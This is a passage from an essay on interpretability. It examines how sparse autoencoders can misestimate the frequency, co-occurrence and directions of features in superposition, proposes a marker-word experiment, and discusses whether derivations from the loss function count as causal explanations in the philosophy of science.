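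Removing latents one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect from the gradient. If a latent has value $a$, the estimated rise in loss from setting it to zero is $-a\,\partial L/\partial a$. This is accurate only if the loss is nearly linear between $a$ and zero. In the toy models, if the network outputs $a$ for a feature of value $x$, the loss is $I(x-a)^2$, which is quadratic in $a$ and has zero slope at $a=x$. The estimate is therefore zero for a perfectly stored feature, although removing it raises the loss by $Ix^2$.

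Removing a latent can also make a feature seem less important than it is. An SAE doesn't reproduce the hidden vector exactly, so researchers usually add the part it misses back unchanged before running the rest of the model. If that part contains some of the feature, setting the latent to zero removes only part of the feature.

### Which features occur together?

The natural estimate of $q_{ij}$ is the fraction of tokens on which two latents are both active. As with firing rates, the average is imposed. If exactly 40 of 16,384 latents are active on each token, a pair of latents is active together on an average of

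$$\frac{40\times39}{16{,}384\times16{,}383} \approx 5.8 \text{ in a million}$$

tokens, whatever the data. Only the differences between pairs carry information about the model.

Even those differences are unreliable when features share a line. Suppose features 1 and 2 form an antipodal pair, so the hidden layer stores $h = x_1 - x_2$. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which the active features have values 1.0 and 0.8. The hidden value is 0.2, so an SAE with the correct feature directions outputs 0.2 for one feature and zero for the other. Both values are wrong, but the SAE's loss is zero because $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-h) = h$ for any $h$, so it still reconstructs $h$ perfectly.

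The two latents never fire together in this SAE, so the measured $q_{12}$ is zero however often the features actually occur together. The toy prediction that features on the same line seldom coincide would therefore pass this test even if it were false. The individual firing rates are much less affected. If the features are independent and each is active with probability 0.1, each latent fires on 9.5% of inputs rather than 10%.

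### Do latents match the model's features?

The example assumed that the SAE had found the right directions. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that it can reach zero reconstruction loss without finding any of them. For instance, let the true features be two perpendicular unit vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$, active one at a time. An SAE could instead use three latents with directions

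$$u = \frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v = \frac{e_1-e_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad -v.$$

It then represents $e_1$ as $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $e_2$ as $(u-v)/\sqrt2$, with no error. Two latents are active on each input instead of one, so a sparsity penalty would favor the true directions. But the penalty helps only if the features are sparse, which is one of the things researchers want to find out.

The theoretical guarantees for SAEs also require sparsity. Cui, Zhang and colleagues prove that the true features are the unique optimum of their simplified SAE in the limit where features are almost never active, provided that no two feature vectors overlap positively. Tang and colleagues approximate the loss by considering one active feature at a time, for $p \le 1/n$, or at most one active feature per input on average. Their bound on the approximation error is $n^2p^2$ times the largest possible reconstruction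 error, so it is informative only when the average number of active features is well below one. If language models have dozens of active features per token, as the usual SAE settings assume, these results don't apply.

Other guarantees allow more active features but need different assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that its training method recovers all the features under a particular statistical model of the data. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses a result from compressed sensing that requires sparse features and a minimum size for any linearly dependent set of feature vectors. Two opposite vectors are linearly dependent, so a network with even one antipodal pair fails the second requirement.

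Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs recover known features, using artificial 100-dimensional data built from 3,200 features, of which 20 were active on average. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in the hidden vectors but found almost none of the features. When frequencies varied widely, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. A survey of firing rates based on such SAEs would therefore miss most of the rare features, which are the ones that should share dimensions if real models behave like the toy network.

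For language models there is no list of true features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues trained control SAEs whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on the interpretability of their latents (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs and 58% for SAEs with completely fixed directions. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. High scores on these tests don't show that the latents have the same directions, firing rates or overlaps as the model's features.

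The latents also change with the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2. Some latents in the larger SAE have a near-copy in the smaller one, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 in one example. In another example, the nearest match has a similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE reconstructs inputs considerably worse when that latent is active, so the latent captures information that the smaller SAE misses.

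A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several latents. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens and splits into ten latents that fire equally often but never together, each fires on 0.1% of tokens. These latents have similar directions, but in the toy network, features that never occur together should point in opposite directions. Splitting can therefore make a real network appear to contradict the prediction when it doesn't.

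Feature absorption also distorts the estimates. Suppose "dog" applies to 5% of tokens and "golden retriever" to 1%, all of them among that 5%. An SAE can use one fewer active latent on the golden retriever tokens by adding the dog direction to the golden retriever latent and switching off the dog latent. The measured frequency of "dog" then falls to 4%, and the two concepts seem never to occur together. Tang and colleagues show that such solutions can be partial minima of the SAE's loss, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss.

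### Features that are not single directions

All these estimates assume that each feature has one direction and that its value affects only how far the hidden vector moves along that direction. The months of the year don't fit this assumption. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier work that found the months arranged in a circle in real language models, and they found the same arrangement in their own word-count network. If a model represents the time of year as a position on this circle, changing the date changes the vector's direction, not its length.

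The number of features is then partly a matter of convention. We could count twelve features, each with a capacity of $1/6$, or one feature that takes up two dimensions. If an SAE divides the circle evenly among 12 latents, neighboring directions overlap by 0.87. With 24 latents, the overlap is 0.97 and each latent fires half as often. The higher overlap and lower firing rate look like increased superposition, even though the plane still represents only one quantity.

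Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that encode whether something is present from those that encode a value. The toy autoencoder's phase diagrams were derived for independent features with one direction each. To extend them to the months of the year, we would have to specify how much each error matters. For example, mistaking January for February may matter less than mistaking it for July, but a sum of separate errors for twelve independent features doesn't reflect this.

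### Attempts to test the toy predictions

The toy network predicts that features that often occur together will be close to perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams compared the overlap $\rho_{ij}$ between latents in Pythia-160M with how often, and how strongly, they were active together. In the most constrained SAE, pairs that were often and strongly active together had overlaps close to zero, as predicted.

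The design of the SAE can explain this result, however. In the constrained version, each latent reads the hidden vector along the same unit vector that it writes, with no bias. Suppose latents $i$ and $j$ have values $z_i$ and $z_j$ that reconstruct $h$ as well as their directions allow. The remaining error is then perpendicular to both directions, and reading along direction $i$ gives

$$z_i + \rho_{ij}z_j.$$

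This matches the intended value $z_i$ only if $\rho_{ij} = 0$. When Costa and Tolooshams added a bias or let each latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, many pairs that often fired together had positive overlaps instead. The hidden vectors came from the same layer of the same model, so the difference comes from the SAE. Costa and Tolooshams state that their measure describes interactions between latents, not between the model's true features.

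Even a reliable measurement would need a more specific prediction to test. Small sets of correlated features get perpendicular vectors in some toy networks, while related words get similar vectors in the narrow text networks of Prieto and colleagues, so either result in a real model would match one of them. A fair test would measure the correlations between features first, then calculate which arrangement of vectors minimizes the loss at the model's width, before looking at how much the model's vectors overlap.

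Evidence on whether rarer features share dimensions more is also indirect. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) argues that the most common tokens each take up a whole latent, while less common tokens with similar meanings share one. This resembles the toy models' prediction, but it concerns how an SAE divides its latents, not how the language model divides its dimensions. A test that measures sharing by the overlap between latents could also mistake two copies of one feature for two features sharing a dimension. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats high similarity between the directions of two latents as a sign that they duplicate each other.

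Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to count how many features a layer holds. They calculate each latent's share $s_i$ of the total activation over many inputs and define the number of effective features as

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i s_i\log s_i.$$

If 100 latents have equal shares, $F = 100$. Unequal shares give a lower $F$. For example, if ten frequent latents split 90% of the activation equally and 90 rare ones split the rest equally, $F$ is about 17.

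In Pythia-70M, the SAE for an early feed-forward layer had 21,000 active latents. The text of Bereska and colleagues' paper gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, about 11 times the number of neurons, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times. Either number suggests far more features than dimensions, but the count depends on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty. In a small test network, the count leveled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings rather than relying on absolute counts.

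They interpret $F$ as the number of neurons needed to avoid interference. In the toy autoencoder, however, storing all 100 features in the last example without overlap would take 100 dimensions, not 17. They checked their method on 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and the counts from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with the counts from the weights. But both counts used the same entropy formula, so the check shows that the SAE preserves the measure without showing that the measure counts stored features.

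Bereska and colleagues also found a case without superposition, in small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence. When they forced the hidden vectors into fewer dimensions, the number of effective features never rose above the number of dimensions, and accuracy collapsed when there were too few dimensions. They suggest that the features in these tasks are active too often to share dimensions. This explanation agrees with the toy network, but they neither measured nor varied how often the features were active.

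### How to test the phase boundary

None of these studies tests where the boundary lies between features that a model drops and features that share a dimension. An SAE alone can't locate this boundary, because a dropped feature has no latent, and neither does a rare feature that the model represents but the SAE misses. To test it, researchers need features that they know in advance.

They could train small language models on text with inserted marker words, each of which determines one or more words later in the passage. The rate of insertion sets a marker's frequency, the number of words it determines sets roughly how much it matters to the loss, and inserting markers together controls their co-occurrence. For each marker, researchers would measure three things:

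- How much its presence lowers the model's loss on the words it determines, which shows whether the model stores it.
- Its direction, estimated from the average difference between hidden vectors for the same passage with and without the marker.
- How much worse the model predicts those words when another marker is present too, which measures interference.

The exact threshold assumes squared error, so it won't carry over to the logarithmic loss, but its general pattern might. For rare, independent features, the condition at the start of this section simplifies to $p_i < 2I_j/I_i$. If researchers halve the frequency of all the stronger markers, the weakest marker the models keep should be about half as important as before. Changing a weak marker's own frequency should make little difference. Weight decay would change this, so the main runs should leave it out.

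A model could also fail to store a rare marker because training ended too soon. To check, researchers could train a wider model on the same data for the same number of steps. If the wider model learns the marker and the narrow one still doesn't after longer training, the more likely explanation is that the narrow model has too few dimensions. Researchers should also repeat each setting with several random starting weights and report every run, not just the average.

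Ordinary text would add thousands of unknown features competing for the same dimensions. An artificial language containing only markers and filler words would avoid this and make the optimum easier to calculate, but it would be less like real training data. Running the experiment on both would show whether the boundary moves when the other features are unknown.

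## Is an explanation from the training objective a causal explanation?

The marker experiment would change the training data and check whether the model's structure changes, which is how researchers usually look for causes. But the derivation behind the experiment doesn't describe a cause. One example is the network with two features and one hidden dimension, where feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1. When $p$ is below 0.16, the antipodal pair has the lowest loss of the candidates in the phase diagram.

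It seems reasonable to explain why a network trained at $p = 0.05$ has an antipodal pair by saying that the pair has a loss of 0.0005, while dropping feature 2 would give 0.0016. This explanation doesn't include the starting weights, the training steps or anything that happens inside the network when it processes an input. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations work by giving information about causes.

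### Changing the data

In James Woodward's account, which Rice quotes, to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if certain factors had been different. The explanation is causal if it shows how the outcome would change under interventions on those factors. An intervention is, roughly, a change to one factor that affects the outcome only through that factor.

Sparsity looks like a cause by this standard. If researchers retrain the network at $p = 0.5$, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of 0.010 and the pair gives 0.046, so the network should drop it. Importance also looks like a cause. At $p = 0.3$ the network should drop feature 2, but raising that feature's importance from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the threshold in $p$ from 0.16 to 0.44, which makes the pair the better choice. A phase diagram therefore shows what would happen under many interventions, as long as training follows the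 minimum.

Making a feature rarer moves the minimum, but it also slows learning. Retraining can therefore show that sparsity affects the structure without showing that it does so by moving the minimum. Nobody can move the minimum while keeping the data, loss and architecture the same, because those three determine where it is.

A cleaner experiment would change how often the two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. At $p = 0.05$, if the features are independent, each is active on 5% of the inputs where the other is active. If that share rises above 17.5%, the pair has a higher loss than dropping feature 2, although each feature still occurs as often as before. If the pair then disappears from trained networks, less frequent exposure to feature 2 can't be the reason.

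### The step that nobody can change

The threshold of 0.16 follows arithmetically from the data and the loss. Researchers can correlate two features that are each active on 5% of inputs, but they can't make both active on 1% of inputs while keeping them independent. Likewise, no experiment can produce a threshold of 0.3 with the same candidates, data and loss.

Some philosophers think steps like this make an explanation non-causal. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, discusses the puzzle of crossing each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once. A route can do this only if at most two of the land masses have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. Everyone who tried therefore failed, and would have failed under any laws of physics. Lange argues that this explanation works by showing that the failures were more necessary than any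 causal law could make them, even though the arrangement of the bridges was also one of their causes.

The lower bound on the squared error of the 50-neuron network without biases is a similar case. The details of the training runs don't matter for explaining why none of them got below that bound.

The antipodal pair isn't necessary in this sense, since training could have stopped somewhere else. Lange's honeycomb example fits it better. Hexagons divide a flat area into equal cells with the least total wall, which is a mathematical theorem. But Lange counts the explanation of why bees build hexagons as causal, because it depends on natural selection having favored bees that saved wax. Only the narrower fact that no other division would use less wax has a distinctively mathematical explanation. Likewise, there is a mathematical explanation of why the pair has a lower loss than dropping feature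 2 at $p = 0.05$, but the explanation of why this network contains a pair is causal.

Even an explanation that calculates minima can be causal by Lange's standard. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, has at least four positions in which it can stay at rest. One way to show this is to write down the potential energy for particular masses and lengths and find where its slope is zero. Lange calls this a causal explanation because the energy function describes the forces acting on the pendulums.

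He contrasts it with an argument from topology. The possible pairs of angles of a double pendulum form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. On a torus, the number of maxima plus minima of a smooth energy function equals the number of saddles. There must be at least one maximum and one minimum, so there are at least two saddles and at least four resting positions in total. The argument holds for any double pendulum, including one with springs and uneven weights.

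The phase diagram resembles the first calculation because it uses the formula for one particular loss, whose gradient drives training much as forces drive the pendulum. Rotating the toy autoencoder's hidden layer never changes its output, and this fact is more like the topological argument. It implies that, with two or more hidden dimensions, any nonzero solution belongs to a family of equally good ones, whatever the data are.

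Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, thinks even the Königsberg explanation is causal. He separates the reasons why something happened from the reasons why those are reasons. In his example, Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it. The window is intact because Joan caught the rock. Jill's throw is why the catch mattered, but it is not a reason why the window is intact.

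The sparse data would be the reason why the network has a pair, and the calculation would show why sparse data have this effect. Skow treats Fisher's sex-ratio argument in the same way. He says the only cause of today's even ratio is that the population was never all male or all female, because any particular mix of males and females in the past would have led to the same result. By the same reasoning, the pair exists because $p$ was below 0.16, not because it was exactly 0.05.

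*Levels of Reasons Why and Answers to Why Questions* (2022) objects that Skow's argument needs the further assumption that only reasons of the first kind can be part of an answer to a why question. Without it, the calculation could also be part of the explanation. This is partly a dispute about what to call an answer. Either way, the derivation shows where the structure would change, which someone couldn't work out from knowing only that sparsity was a cause.

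A different response is to loosen Woodward's account. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018), Woodward himself considers keeping the what-if questions but dropping the requirement that the answers describe interventions, or allowing generalizations that hold for mathematical reasons. Saatsi and Pexton make a similar case for explanations of regularities in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation* (2013), using Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate to its body mass. Alexander Reutlinger has also extended the idea to non-causal explanations.

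Kuorikoski argues in an abstract for the *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium* that this can't rescue mathematical explanations. If explaining means tracking objective dependence, we need to know what makes claims about what would happen if the mathematics were different true, and he doubts that we can know this. In his view, apparent mathematical explanations are either very abstract descriptions of mechanisms or new ways of describing the thing to be explained.

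I think the phase diagram mostly avoids this problem, because its useful what-if questions don't require different arithmetic.

The question is what happens if the features become rarer, more important or more correlated. The same kind of question can be asked about the threshold, which rises from 0.160 to 0.182 when the bias is removed from the network.

### Leaving out the training run

Rice argues that optimality models explain non-causally, more because of what they leave out than because they use mathematics. One of his examples is a model of dung flies, which predicts that they copulate for 41 minutes (the observed average is 36). The prediction depends on a trade-off, because a male can't copulate and look for another mate at the same time. Rice finds it unclear what it would mean to intervene on this trade-off. He adds that the causes in an evolving population are too entangled to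 change one at a time.

These arguments are weaker for toy networks. The trade-off in these networks is between storing feature 2 and avoiding interference with feature 1, and researchers can remove it by adding a second hidden dimension. They can also remove the output ReLU, after which sparsity no longer affects the optimal weights. They set the sparsity, the importances and the width separately. In a language model trained on ordinary text, features are entangled much as Rice describes, because changing how often one topic appears also changes how often many others do.

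Rice also argues that an explanation can be better for omitting the actual history. If nearly every run ends with a pair, a list of one run's weight updates wouldn't show that the others ended the same way. In *Explanatory Abstractions*, Jansson and Saatsi (2016) respond to the general view that abstract explanations work by showing what an outcome doesn't depend on. They hold that information about what it does depend on explains the outcome. The phase diagram gives this information directly, but it shows what the outcome doesn't depend on only if someone has also shown that the starting weights don't matter.

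Michael Strevens accepts that explanations can omit most of the history but still counts them as causal. To explain why a ball rolls to the bottom of a basin, it is enough to say that it started somewhere on the rim, which is still a fact about its causes. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Depth*, his method starts from a true causal model that entails the event and extracts the factors that made a difference. For a network, we would start with a complete record of the training run and delete whatever made no difference. This would leave the data, the loss, the architecture and the fact that training leads from starting weights like these to the pair, but the derivation doesn't contain that last fact.

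How much this matters depends on the sparsity. At $p = 0.05$, if training has reached weights that store only feature 1, giving feature 2 a small weight of the opposite sign lowers the loss, so training can leave this solution. At $p = 0.13$, storing both features with opposite signs still gives a lower loss than storing only feature 1 (0.0031 against 0.0039), but adding a small weight of either sign for feature 2 raises the loss. Storing only feature 1 is therefore a local minimum, and the starting weights may determine which structure the network ends up with.

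Potochnik's criterion in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality* (2007) separates these two cases. She treats an optimality model as a causal explanation that cites only the influence of selection. The explanation is adequate if the causes it cites make the outcome about as probable as all the causes together would. The data and the loss could meet this condition at $p = 0.05$, but they might not at $p = 0.13$, because knowing the starting weights could change the odds considerably. In *Optimality Explanations*, Rice calls such a model a "censored causal explanation" and argues for an alternative.

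In *Explanatory Independence and Epistemic Interdependence*, Potochnik adds that an optimality model can explain a trait on its own and still need other research to confirm it. This describes the toy networks well. The explanation of the pair can leave out the training steps, but researchers had to train networks to test it.

### Why the structure is there and how it works

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The two levels below it cover the algorithm, with the representations it uses, and the physical implementation. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation partly because the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which a customer presents the goods. This explanation holds whether the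 machine uses decimal or binary numbers.

A derivation from the loss resembles an explanation at Marr's computational level, because it relates a structure to the task. But it also uses the architecture, which that level leaves out. In the noisy regression task, for example, the task alone determines that ridge regression gives the best estimate. To explain why the optimal linear attention layer takes one gradient step instead, we also need to know what the layer can compute.

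Neuroscientists have used trained networks to ask Marr's why question about brains. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Ask "Why" Questions of Minds and Brains*, propose comparing networks trained on different tasks. People are unusually bad at recognizing upside-down faces. Networks trained to recognize faces show the same weakness, while networks trained only on objects don't, which suggests that the weakness comes from optimizing for face recognition. Changing the task is an intervention, like retraining the autoencoder at a different sparsity. But here the optimum hasn't been calculated, so other weights might do as well without the weakness.

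Cao and Yamins, who also attribute similarities between brains and networks to a shared task, argue that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. If they are right, it is harder to infer a network's mechanism from a toy task than from a difficult one. The counting task, for example, is easy enough that a small network can solve it in more than one way.

Why training produced a structure is also a separate question from how the structure produces an output. Suppose the network with the antipodal pair receives $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0$. The hidden value is 0.9, the first output is 0.9, and the ReLU turns the second output from $-0.9$ into zero. If a researcher changes the hidden value to $-0.4$ by hand, the outputs become 0 and 0.4. This explanation of how the network works would be just as true if someone had typed in the weights without any training. Once the weights are fixed, changing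 the training data has no effect on the outputs.

The two questions can have different answers even when the weights look alike. Features can share a neuron because of their random starting weights or because neurons are scarce, and they produce outputs in the same way in both cases. Conversely, the four-head attention layer made the same predictions whether or not one of its heads was idle, so the optimum didn't determine which heads computed them. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find that out, work usually called circuit analysis.

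Recent philosophical work on interpretability has focused on circuit analysis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are about the model itself, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Tracing the hidden value through the antipodal pair fits this definition. The derivation of the 0.16 threshold can be tested by retraining, but it falls outside the definition because it leaves out the steps between input and output. However, a complete circuit analysis of the network trained at $p = 0.05$ would not show that the same network should drop feature 2 when trained at $p = 0.5$.
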